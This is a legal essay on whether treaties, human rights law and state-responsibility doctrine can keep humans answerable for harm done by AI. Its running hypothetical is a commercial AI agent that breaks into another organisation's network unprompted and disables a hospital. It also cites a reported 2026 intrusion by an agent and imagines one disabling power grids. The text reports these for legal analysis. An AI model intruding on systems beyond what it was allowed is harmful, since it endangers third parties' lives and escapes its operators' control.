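Two of these bans began with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited only the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war. After the Protocol, states took 47 years to agree on a treaty banning biological weapons in all circumstances and 68 years to agree on one for chemical weapons. A complete ban on mines came about a year after the CCW's amended protocol of 1996, which only restricted them. Governments that wanted the ban negotiated it outside the CCW, where no single state could block it, but Russia, China and the United States did not join.

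### The Corfu Channel case

New treaties take a long time to make, and the states that matter most may not join them. The best argument for doing without a new treaty comes from *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), an International Court of Justice judgment about naval mines.

On 22 October 1946, in peacetime, four British warships sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* hit a mine in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* hit another while towing the damaged ship. Britain reported 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same strait.

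Britain never proved who had laid the mines. It formally accused Albania, which had no navy, but mainly argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified to seeing mines being loaded onto the ships. The Court found this evidence insufficient for so grave a charge and concluded that the minelayers were unknown.

The Court still had to decide whether Albania was responsible for mines that somebody else had put in its waters. It held that Albania's control of the area did not alone show that its government knew, or should have known, about the minelaying, and did not shift the burden of proof. But a victim state can rarely investigate inside another state's territory, so the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

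The evidence that Albania knew about the minelaying was fairly strong. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. The Court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night the experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past an Albanian lookout post, and observers there saw and heard it clearly. The Court concluded that Albania must have known. One dissenting judge, Zoričić, objected that nobody had established the date of the minelaying or the weather at the time, so the lookouts might have missed it.

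Because of that knowledge, Albania had a duty to warn. Albanian lookouts reported the warships almost two hours before the first explosion, and the authorities did nothing. Britain had based the duty to give notice of the minefield on a Hague convention of 1907 and on general principles of law and humanity. The Court set the convention aside because it applied in wartime. It relied instead on three general principles: "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states. The last of these is an early source for the modern duty of due diligence. The Court held, by eleven votes to five, that Albania was responsible and had to pay compensation.

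The other relevant holding went against Britain. Its navy had swept the channel in November without Albania's consent, which Britain said was partly to secure the mines as evidence. The Court unanimously found that this violated Albanian sovereignty, although it treated Albania's conduct after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance. Even if states owe stricter duties of humanity in peacetime, Albania's breach did not entitle Britain to enforce the law itself in Albanian waters.

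### How far the argument carries

Someone who wants to apply the responsibility principle to civilian AI could point out that the Court found a humanitarian duty in peacetime without needing the wartime treaty that contained a similar one. They could add that the law of war permits much killing that would be criminal in peacetime. If a human must answer for a machine's part in killing even in war, peacetime law should require at least as much when a commercial agent kills hospital patients.

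This argument is serious and does not require extending the CCW beyond its scope, but it is incomplete. The Court found a separate duty that already applied in peacetime, rather than extending the 1907 convention. An advocate would therefore have to show that human responsibility for machines is itself an elementary consideration of humanity. The 2019 principles are weak evidence for that because they are not binding even in war. The Court also cited two other grounds and did not say whether considerations of humanity alone would have been enough.

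The duty it found was also specific. A state that knows of a deadly danger in its waters must warn the people heading towards it. In the hospital example, the closest parallel would be a government in country A that learns of the break-in while there is still time to move the patients. It should warn country B. The judgment would not make anyone at the company answer for the deaths.

The Court held Albania responsible without identifying anyone who had laid the mines or decided not to warn the ships. The case is therefore a helpful precedent if "human responsibility" can mean the responsibility of an institution run by people, but it offers almost no support if the term means that an individual must be held responsible.

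People have also compared war and peace to argue both for stricter rules on police and for looser rules in war. As Longuet recounts, campaigners have asked why police may shoot citizens with expanding bullets considered too cruel to use against soldiers. In 1965 two members of the American cabinet, Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, defended the use of gas in Vietnam by saying that police forces everywhere used it. Longuet rejects both arguments because the two settings raise different problems. State practice since 1949 has also treated them differently. Police have kept their expanding bullets, and in 1993 states expressly allowed them to use tear gas. The Court's remark has not been enough to extend either wartime ban to peacetime.

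Still, in both cases states could give a reason for treating peacetime differently. It is harder to think of a good reason why no one should answer for a civilian system, although companies would certainly object to the cost of making individual employees liable.

### Limits of the comparison

In these examples, a weapons ban applies in peacetime when states write a treaty that says so, and it applies to companies when national law makes them liable. Customary law extended the ban on expanding bullets from wars between states to civil wars, but no further. *Corfu Channel* shows that a court can sometimes find a peacetime duty, at least a duty to warn, without a treaty.

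These are only a few cases, and they are familiar largely because states agreed on a rule. A comparison of successful treaties will tend to miss the failures. Trabucco, who compares bullets and chemical weapons with military AI for the Hoover Institution, observes that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Trabucco also notes that inspectors could count chemical stockpiles and supervise their destruction, whereas algorithms leave few physical traces.

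The bans differ from the responsibility principle in a larger way, which a longer list of cases would not change. The bans concern objects or acts of violence, and a chemist who makes sarin for an attack breaks the rule by making it. The responsibility principle concerns who answers for a decision, including a lawful one that turns out badly, and it bans nothing. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest because it obliges states to make people and companies liable, but only for doing what the Convention forbids. The company in the hospital example ran a lawful product on a lawful task, so even a perfect copy of Article VII would not settle who answers for the deaths.

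## Human rights law: what treaty bodies and courts have decided

Human rights law applies in peacetime, so it does not have the limit that excludes the hospital example from the CCW. Paragraph 65 of the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) already addresses autonomous weapons. The Committee's eighteen independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties. Their general comments explain how they interpret parts of the treaty, and No. 36 covers Article 6, the right to life.

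Under paragraph 65, states that use, trade or develop weapons of any kind "must always consider their impact on the right to life". They should also not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" without proof that their use conforms with Article 6 and other relevant international law. This applies "either in times of war or in times of peace". The paragraph does not specify who must provide the proof, or to whom.

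One reason the Committee gave was that these weapons raise difficult questions about "legal responsibility for their use". The responsibility principle addresses the same concern, but paragraph 65 raises the questions without requiring that a human remain responsible. The paragraph also concerns only weapons, so an argument about civilian AI has to draw on the rest of the general comment.

### How the Committee settled the wording

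The Committee first adopted the paragraph provisionally, in brackets, as UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2016) records. It then invited comments. According to International Law Blog's *The UK and the Right to Life* (2017), Britain "strongly urged" the Committee to delete the part against developing such weapons, arguing that nobody knew whether they would ever exist.

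The UN Human Rights Committee held its main debate on 3 April 2018, and the *Summary record of the 3481st meeting* (2018) shows how unsure the members were. Some states had objected that new weapons were a matter for humanitarian law. Yuval Shany, the Israeli law professor responsible for the draft, proposed dropping the reference to development and addressing only the weapons' use. Ahmed Fathalla wanted to keep the reference, as did Christof Heyns, who had raised the subject at the UN in 2013 and had since joined the Committee.

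The exception also changed. Shany first proposed to allow such weapons only under a "normative framework" that clearly provided for lawful use. Sarah Cleveland thought this might still imply that no adequate law existed, and suggested asking whether the weapons' use conformed with existing or new law. Members also deleted "fully" from "fully autonomous", so the paragraph covered more weapons. Shany opposed a complete ban, pointing out that machines have no compassion but also no fear or hatred, which sometimes lead soldiers to commit war crimes.

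Two days later the Committee adopted the paragraph, as UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018) reports. In October it moved the paragraph next to the one on armed conflict, because weapons development seemed to fit better there, but kept the words "times of peace" (the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018)). The version that Shany read out in April opposed weapons being "developed or put into operation", while the published text has "and" instead of "or". This small difference may matter to a defence ministry, because a state that wanted to develop such a weapon without deploying it could rely on the "and".

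General comments are not binding, but in a 2010 case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice wrote that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretations of the Covenant. Paragraph 65 probably deserves less weight than most, because a general comment normally summarises what the Committee has already decided in individual cases, and it had decided no cases on autonomous weapons. Olivier de Frouville warned colleagues that they had no experience of the subject and preferred to delete the conclusion. The chair, Yuji Iwasawa, was also reluctant to keep it.

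Heyns replied that the sentence set no new standard and reaffirmed that any use of these weapons must comply with international law. This is a fair defence of the Committee's mandate, but it makes the paragraph less useful, because if the paragraph only reaffirms Article 6, anyone who wants more from human rights law has to find it in that article.

### Could an autonomous weapon ever comply?

Campaigners and scholars disagree about whether a weapon could ever meet the Committee's condition. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued in a 2014 report, *Shaking the Foundations*, that fully autonomous weapons threatened the right to life, human dignity and the right to a remedy. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds the rights to peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort, and it must be necessary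 and proportionate. On this account, a machine cannot read the subtle cues that show whether a person is dangerous, weigh how much force is appropriate or talk someone into surrendering.

The organisation regards many of these defects as "intrinsic and immutable". It therefore wants a treaty that covers law enforcement as well as war and bans autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or target people.

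Shany (2024), in *To Use AI or Not to Use AI?*, reads paragraph 65 as a moratorium. Many of the objections depend on the state of the technology, and Shany thinks the weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful. With enough data and adequate safeguards, including real-time human control and accountability after the event, future weapons might comply. But Shany doubts that human control will last, because supervisors will understand machines less as the machines get better at fast, complex decisions. If the moratorium ends only when supervision works, it may therefore never end, unless states settle for nominal supervision.

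Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024), in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence*, also find no outright ban in paragraph 65, but think states have enough reason to refrain from fully autonomous weapons while doubts about compliance persist. They pay more attention to a state's duty to investigate and prosecute unlawful killings, which is hard to meet if there is "only an indirect link" between what people did and the machine's decision to kill. Even where a human supervised the system, those involved may blame a technical error, and the system may be too opaque for anyone to check. They conclude that a state using such weapons must make sure nobody evades responsibility for unlawful deaths.

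A year later Shany took a stricter line on control. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers do, and still argue for meaningful human control. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never oblige them to, so a soldier can always decide to spare someone. A machine that attacks every lawful target removes that choice. They find some support for their argument in humanitarian law and more in human rights law, which emphasizes dignity. They acknowledge that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh the argument, and that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken it.

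This brings Shany closer to Human Rights Watch, though for a different reason. But it has little bearing on civilian AI, because arguments about dignity and mercy concern a decision to kill a particular person, or at least to attack a target. In the hospital example, the agent never selects a patient, and no human or machine has decided that anyone should die. Shany and Shereshevsky also leave responsibility for violations outside their argument.

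The arguments about what the state owes after a death are more useful, because they apply even when no weapon is involved. Human Rights Watch argues that command responsibility, which makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, fits autonomous weapons badly because the operator often cannot foresee what the system will do and cannot punish it afterwards. A manager who supervises a commercial AI agent is in much the same position.

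### From weapons to private companies

The right to life has always applied whether or not a weapon is involved. In the leading European ruling, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the duty to protect life covers "any activity, whether public or not", in which lives may be at stake. The case arose from a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul on 28 April 1993, which buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. Experts had warned of the danger almost two years earlier, and the Court found that Turkey had breached its duty.

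The UN Human Rights Committee takes a similarly broad view. It defines a deprivation of life as harm that is intentional "or otherwise foreseeable and preventable", and includes omissions. It also lists industrial accidents among the conditions that states should address. Its definition would not exclude a death caused by software.

The tip was public, but the hospital agent belongs to a company. The standard case on threats from private parties is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A schoolteacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, and in 1988 shot him and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The European Court held that a state breaches its positive obligation if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life from a third party and failed to take reasonable steps. The family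 lost because they could not show that the police should have recognised such a risk in time.

The Committee cites *Osman* but describes the duty more broadly. Under paragraph 21, states must take reasonable positive measures, without disproportionate burdens on themselves, against "reasonably foreseeable threats to life originating from private persons and entities". These measures include "continuous supervision" of private bodies such as transport companies, hospitals and security firms. AI developers are not on the list, but the list only gives examples, and a company whose product can shut down a hospital belongs on it at least as much as a transport company does.

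After a death, the right to a remedy applies. The classic statement of this right is the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), about a student who disappeared in 1981. The Court found that officials were behind the disappearance, but it added that a state may be responsible even when a private person did the harm or nobody can identify who did, if the state lacked due diligence in preventing the violation or responding to it. The state must investigate seriously, punish those responsible and compensate the victims.

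A remedy needs someone who can provide it or face punishment, and an AI agent can do neither. The Inter-American Court accepted that a state does not breach its duty to investigate merely because an investigation fails to produce a satisfactory result. Human rights law therefore obliges a state to look for a responsible human without guaranteeing that there is one. If country A investigates the hospital deaths properly and finds that no one at the company broke any rule, A may have done all this duty requires.

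The best reply relies on a duty that applies before anyone dies. Article 6 requires states to protect life "by law", which the Committee reads as including a legal framework against all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private actors. A state that knew its law left nobody answerable for deaths caused by AI agents, and did nothing, would arguably already be in breach. This argument is sound but limited, because a government could point to its existing offence of negligent homicide and its ordinary rules on compensation, and a court would have to find that these were not enough.

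### Must an individual answer?

Two European rulings indicate fairly clearly that the person held responsible need not always be an individual. In *Calvelli and Ciglio v. Italy* (2002), a baby died two days after birth, and the prosecution of the doctor ran out of time. The parents had accepted a settlement from the insurers of the doctor and the clinic. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because an unintentional death does not always require criminal proceedings, and a civil remedy can suffice in cases of medical negligence.

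In the rubbish tip case, by contrast, Turkish courts convicted two mayors only of neglecting their duties, without addressing their responsibility for the deaths, and gave them suspended fines worth less than ten euros each. Turkey also ordered compensation, which the family never received. The European Court held that where officials fully realise the likely consequences of a dangerous activity and still fail to act, the lack of a criminal prosecution may itself breach the right to life, whatever other remedies exist.

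Human Rights Watch reads the right to a remedy as a duty to ensure individual accountability. That is correct for intentional killings and, since *Öneryıldız*, for serious recklessness by officials, but it overstates the law on ordinary negligence. The Committee leans towards Human Rights Watch's view, since it considers a criminal investigation normally necessary and wants investigators to examine the liability of superior officials. But an investigation need not lead to a prosecution. If the hospital deaths resulted from a careless configuration, compensation from the company would probably be a sufficient remedy. If its executives knew that the agent had broken into other networks and released it anyway, the families would have a much stronger argument for a criminal trial, although they would still have to persuade a court to apply a rule about officials to executives.

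### Rulings on automated decisions

Another group of rulings concerns decisions that computers make about people. Shany cites an emerging right not to be subject to automated decisions to support the objection to machines that kill. The strongest version of this right is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives effect to the right to data protection in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way.

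The leading judgment came from the EU Court of Justice in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision.

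If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from the bank, which did not have one, or from SCHUFA, which would not have counted as the decision-maker. The Court closed this gap in accountability by looking at which step determined the outcome. A similar approach would help when a developer and a customer each say the other was in charge of an AI agent.

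Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to object. It has three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the decision may be automated at first, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

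In February 2025 the same court ruled that a customer rejected after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the personal data to reach its result. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused the customer a contract costing ten euros a month because the check, by Dun & Bradstreet, found the customer not creditworthy enough. A complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation, but showing how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

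The political trend since then has been towards a looser rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The right to human intervention would remain.

National courts have examined more closely whether human involvement affects the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their involvement was more than symbolic. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a related approach under American constitutional law in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult a commercial score that predicted reoffending, but the score could not determine the sentence, and judges had to give independent reasons for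 the sentence they imposed. In 2020, by contrast, a court in The Hague relied on the right to private life to strike down a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, mainly because outsiders could not check how it worked. The court did not require a human decision-maker.

These rulings usually require reasons and a way to challenge the outcome, and sometimes a human who can change it. Only *Loomis* comes close to reserving the decision for a human, and the law had already assigned sentencing to judges. The human in Article 22 also has a different role from the human in the responsibility principle. An employee who reviews a loan refusal exercises control, but the company pays the fine or the damages. Article 22 would not help the hospital patients, because the agent made no decision about them and may never have processed their data.

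### The hospital and the border

The families could bring a claim against country B, where the patients died. The patients were plainly within B's jurisdiction, and B had to supervise its hospitals, including private ones. The Committee also wants states to prepare contingency plans, where necessary, for "massive cyber-attacks resulting in disruption of essential services". Disabling one hospital may not count as "massive", but the families would have a reasonable case if B had never required hospitals to keep working without their network. Such a claim would hold the victims' own government responsible, though the company and the government best placed to regulate it were in country A.

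The claim against A rests on paragraph 22 of the general comment, which requires a state to take measures to ensure that activities on its territory are consistent with Article 6 if they have "a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. The paragraph expressly covers companies based in the state's territory. Until July 2026, a government might have argued that it could not foresee a commercial agent breaking into another organisation's network unprompted. The Hugging Face intrusion makes that much harder to argue. The impact was also direct in an important sense, because no human decision came between the agent's action and the hospital's failure.

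But A does not have to prevent every death caused by an agent. If it required developers to test and monitor their agents, enforced those rules and investigated the deaths, it probably met its obligation. The families would then have no human rights claim against A and would have to rely on ordinary civil law.

Courts and treaty bodies also disagree about whether people abroad can bring such a claim. In *Yassin v. Canada* (2017), which concerned two Canadian companies building in an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, the Human Rights Committee accepted that a state may sometimes have to prevent its companies from impairing rights abroad. But it declared the complaint inadmissible because the link to Canada's conduct was too weak. The Inter-American Court went further in an advisory opinion on the environment the same year. It said that people harmed across a border come within the jurisdiction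 of the state that effectively controls the activity causing the harm. Under that test, the hospital patients would be within A's jurisdiction.

The European Court has refused to go that far. In *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people in Portugal complained about greenhouse gas emissions from other European states as well as their own. The Court held that the other states' control over emissions did not bring people in Portugal within their jurisdiction. A year earlier, in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom*, it had allowed two people living abroad to complain about British surveillance, because Britain had intercepted and searched their messages on its own territory. The hospital families would probably lose on the present case law. They could argue that A's failure to regulate also happened on its own territory, but so did the other states' emissions in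 *Duarte Agostinho*, and in *Wieder* the state itself had intercepted the messages.

The choice of country A matters even more. American and Chinese companies build most frontier AI. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States is a party, but it has not accepted the Committee's procedure for individual complaints, and it has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory. If A is the United States or China, as is most likely, no international human rights body could hear the families' complaint against it under the Covenant.

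### How much of the principle carries over

Human rights law is consistent with the idea that a machine cannot bear accountability, because it places its obligations on states and has never treated a machine as capable of holding them.

Human rights law is less satisfactory on the requirement that a human remain accountable. It always holds states responsible for their own failures, but it holds individuals responsible only for the gravest conduct and binds companies through national law, if the state has passed one. Even non-binding guidance on AI mostly follows this approach. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which Gomes Beirão and Wouters praise for its caution about life-and-death decisions, asks states to ensure that responsibility is always attributed to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", so holding a company responsible would be enough. A 2023 toolkit for police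 from INTERPOL and the UN's crime research institute, also non-binding, is stricter. As Gomes Beirão and Wouters read it, the staff who work with an AI system bear ultimate responsibility for the resulting decisions and should therefore keep control of it.

Human rights law is much wider in scope than the 2019 principle, which is limited to "decisions on the use of weapons systems". Human rights law covers foreseeable threats to life, whether or not anyone decided to cause harm, so it applies to the hospital. It would help less if the agent had only destroyed a company's accounts, because no life would be at stake and the owners would have to rely on another right.

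The principle's idea of responsibility across a system's whole life cycle is the part that applies most readily to civilian AI. States must consider the right to life when they study, develop and acquire weapons, and their duty to regulate other dangerous activities begins before any harm occurs. Öneryıldız won his case partly because the authorities had not acted on a warning they received in 1991. A government that received a safety test showing that an AI agent attacked networks would be in a similar position. But the duty at each stage falls on the state, so the engineer who ran the test and the manager who ignored it are accountable only if national law makes them so.

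### Risks that have no victim yet

The responsibility principle is mostly about who answers for harm afterwards. That may be little use if a catastrophic AI accident, such as an agent disabling power grids across several countries, does more damage than anyone can repair. Human rights law has the advantage of including a duty to prevent harm. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state may violate Article 6 through a threat to life "even if such threats and situations do not result in loss of life". The Committee also extends its concern to future generations when it addresses climate change and the environment.

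The Committee cites *Chongwe v. Zambia* (2000) for threats that don't result in death, but the ruling is narrower than that sentence. Police had shot and wounded an opposition politician, who survived, so the victim was known. The *Osman* test likewise concerns "an identified individual or individuals", but nobody can name the people who might die when a future model fails.

Complaints about large and uncertain dangers have usually failed at this point. In 1982 the Committee considered a resident's complaint, brought on behalf of present and future generations, about radioactive waste near homes in Port Hope, Ontario. It thought the case raised serious issues about the right to life but rejected it because the residents had not first used the Canadian courts. It treated the mention of future generations as an expression of concern and did not decide whether anyone could complain for them.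 In *Bordes and Temeharo v. France* (1996), people in French Polynesia tried to stop nuclear tests. The Committee found that they had not shown a real enough threat to their own lives to count as victims.

The European Court found a partial way around this in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). It refused to treat four elderly women as individual victims of climate change, but let their association bring the case, and held that Switzerland had breached the right to private and family life by failing to put an adequate regulatory framework in place. An association worried about AI might try the same argument, but the Court tied its rule on associations to the particular features of climate change. The Court could also rely on an extensive scientific record of how emissions cause harm and how much states need to cut them, whereas there is much less agreement about the probability of an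 AI catastrophe or which regulations would prevent it.

The Committee can act without a victim when it reviews a state's periodic report on how it applies the Covenant. Shany thinks these reviews give the Committee a unique opportunity to refine the rules for military AI. The Committee could also legally ask about civilian models, including what a government requires of developers before they release one. But a review ends with recommendations to the government, and no company or individual has to answer to the Committee.

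## State responsibility: a doctrinal test on a private AI developer

Country B can bring its own claim against country A over the hospital deaths under the law of state responsibility, without going through a human rights body. The International Law Commission (2007), a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, adopted the standard articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles never became a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats many of them as customary law.

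The articles cannot by themselves be the legal basis for the responsibility principle, because they contain no duties about machines, weapons or anything else. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if some conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The obligation has to come from another rule, in a treaty or in custom. Roberto Ago, who gave the project its basic structure, deliberately separated defining a duty from deciding whether a state has broken it and what follows. Lawyers call the duties "primary rules" and the rules on breach "secondary rules".

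The 2019 principle that human responsibility must be retained is not binding and concerns weapons, so A breaches no obligation by ignoring it in peacetime and is not responsible on that basis. If a later treaty obliged states to keep humans answerable for civilian AI, the articles would apply to it immediately, since they cover every kind of international obligation. Until then, B has to rely on an existing duty.

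B might first argue that the company's conduct counts as A's own, but private conduct is normally not attributable to a state. The main exceptions are when the company exercises governmental authority, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The control must extend to the specific operation, so subsidies or even state ownership of an AI developer would not be enough. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that a system's autonomy makes no difference to attribution. This is right for a system launched by a state's own cyber command, but it does not always hold for one run by a contractor, because the International Law Commission excludes conduct that was only incidental to an operation and escaped the state's control.

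### From smelter fumes to greenhouse gases

B's better argument is that A itself failed in its duty of due diligence. That duty can apply even where private people did the harm. In the Commission's example, a crowd of private individuals seizes an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the building.

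The case law on pollution begins with a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide crossed the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had to make sure that the smelter complied. *Trail Smelter* is a slightly awkward precedent for due diligence, however, because the tribunal did not have to decide whether Canada had been careless. Canada had already agreed to pay for any damage that the tribunal found.

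Carelessness was central to the *Pulp Mills* case. Uruguay had authorised two foreign companies to build pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required each country to notify the other of such plans through a joint commission. Uruguay gave one mill its initial environmental authorisation in February 2005, but Argentina did not begin to receive the file until August. The International Court of Justice (2010) held that Uruguay had breached its duty to notify Argentina. It had also breached its duty to negotiate by authorising construction before the talks ended. Uruguay could not put its own legislation ahead of these obligations.

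Argentina lost its pollution claim. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the Court's finding that there was "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence. Argentina received no compensation, only a declaration that Uruguay had broken the procedural rules. The judgment still extended the law. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the Court recognised environmental impact assessment as an obligation under general international law in such situations. A state can therefore breach its duties before any harm occurs, but a state that claims it was harmed must prove that the other state was careless.

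In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on a situation closer to that of an AI developer. A private company may explore for minerals on the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the opinion addressed what the sponsor owes if the company causes damage. The chamber held that a sponsor must do its best to make the company comply but does not have to guarantee that it will. A sponsor also fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the science is incomplete.

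A sponsor that takes all the necessary measures owes nothing, even if the company cannot pay for all the damage. The chamber recognised this gap and suggested a trust fund to fill it. It also generally declined to ask less of developing countries, because companies might then look for lenient "sponsors of convenience". AI developers, which would not need a sponsor, could also move to countries with weaker rules.

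The climate opinion of July 2025 is the most useful of these authorities for B. The UN General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice what states owe each other over greenhouse gases. The Court held that states must regulate private actors, and that a state that fails to do so is responsible for its own omission, even if the private conduct is not attributable to it. This answered some governments' objection that private emissions are not attributable to states. The Court also held that a state can be in breach even if its conduct caused no damage, and that causation matters only when another state seeks reparation. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one restates rules that the Court regards as already binding on every state.

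### What reasonable care requires

A state breaches the duty if it knew or should have known of a serious risk, had the capacity to reduce it, and failed to take reasonable measures.

Foreseeability is objective. The International Law Commission asks what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government can't defend itself by showing that its officials never looked or that the company underestimated the risk. The Commission defines risk as the combined effect of probability and magnitude. A high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disaster is enough, but a very low probability of merely significant harm is not. A safe activity can also become risky. The Commission's examples are a reservoir after an earthquake and a structure in which scientists discover a weakness.

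The standard is stricter for rich states because they have greater capacity. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal", and that more is required of it as its economy develops. The United States and China could hardly argue that they lack the means to supervise AI developers.

Reasonable measures include legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. A state must set up a regulatory framework for private activities and apply it. The Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm would require states to authorise hazardous activities in advance, based on a risk assessment, and to monitor them afterwards. The Court added in 2025 that non-binding standards can help determine how much care is due. If most governments with advanced AI industries adopted the same voluntary testing standard,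 a government that ignored it would find it harder to show that it had been careful.

A state cannot define due diligence by its own usual practice. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used against Union merchant ships. In the later arbitration, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal objected in 1872 that Britain had overlooked a neutral state's obligation "to amend its laws when they were insufficient". The case concerned wartime neutrality, under rules that Britain and the United States had agreed for the arbitration, so it is only an analogy for peacetime, but it is a good one when a government pleads that it had no law on AI.

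### Does the duty cover software?

Most of these authorities concern pollution, and a hospital's computer network is not part of the environment. The Commission's articles on prevention also cover harm to people and property, but only harm caused through "physical consequences". The Commission explains that the activity itself must have a physical quality from which the harm follows. It wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy, which have little in common with a hospital failure. The deaths are physical, but they result from what the agent did as software, not from heat or fumes at a data centre. B would therefore be safer relying on the broader customary duty than on these articles.

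States disagree about whether that duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology, but described this as a voluntary norm. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have since doubted that there is enough state practice for a binding rule, and in 2021 the United States expressed similar doubt that due diligence is a general obligation. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regard the duty as binding online, and the African Union adopted that position in 2024.

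The main question is whether due diligence is a general rule or must develop separately in each field. A general rule would cover computers unless states have excluded them. If each field needs its own custom, states' description of the 2015 norm as voluntary is strong evidence against a duty. The general view seems better, because the *Corfu Channel* judgment stated the duty in general terms and did not concern pollution. The climate opinion adds a little support, because the Court applied an old duty to a new problem, although it stayed within environmental law.

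Even a binding duty might be narrow. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts that due diligence binds states, but mainly as a duty to stop a harmful operation once the state knows or should know about it. Its experts did not accept a general duty to take preventive measures. On this view, A would have no duty until it could have detected the break-in, which may be too late for the patients. Under the environmental version, the duty begins once a serious risk exists.

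Some recent writing on AI favours the wider version. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have an obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The paper relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. It treats this as a general principle of international law and uses the right to life to turn it into a duty to regulate.

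Four months later, the Court gave precaution a more modest role, as a guide to what due diligence requires "where applicable". This may help Druzin and colleagues, because they would not need to show that precaution is a separate source of duties. The Commission's definition of risk also helps them, since it includes a low probability of disaster. Evidence is a greater difficulty, because the Court set a stringent standard for climate change on the basis that the risk was "indisputably established", whereas Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree on the probability of extinction. This is less of a problem for B, because an agent has already broken into another organisation's systems unprompted.

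### The hospital example, step by step

B should complain that A failed to regulate and supervise the company, rather than about the break-in itself. To attribute the break-in to A, B would have to show that the company acted for A, and on the facts it did not. The failure to regulate is easy to attribute because legislatures and regulators, including provincial ones, are organs of the state. A therefore could not excuse itself by saying that only a provincial regulator was at fault.

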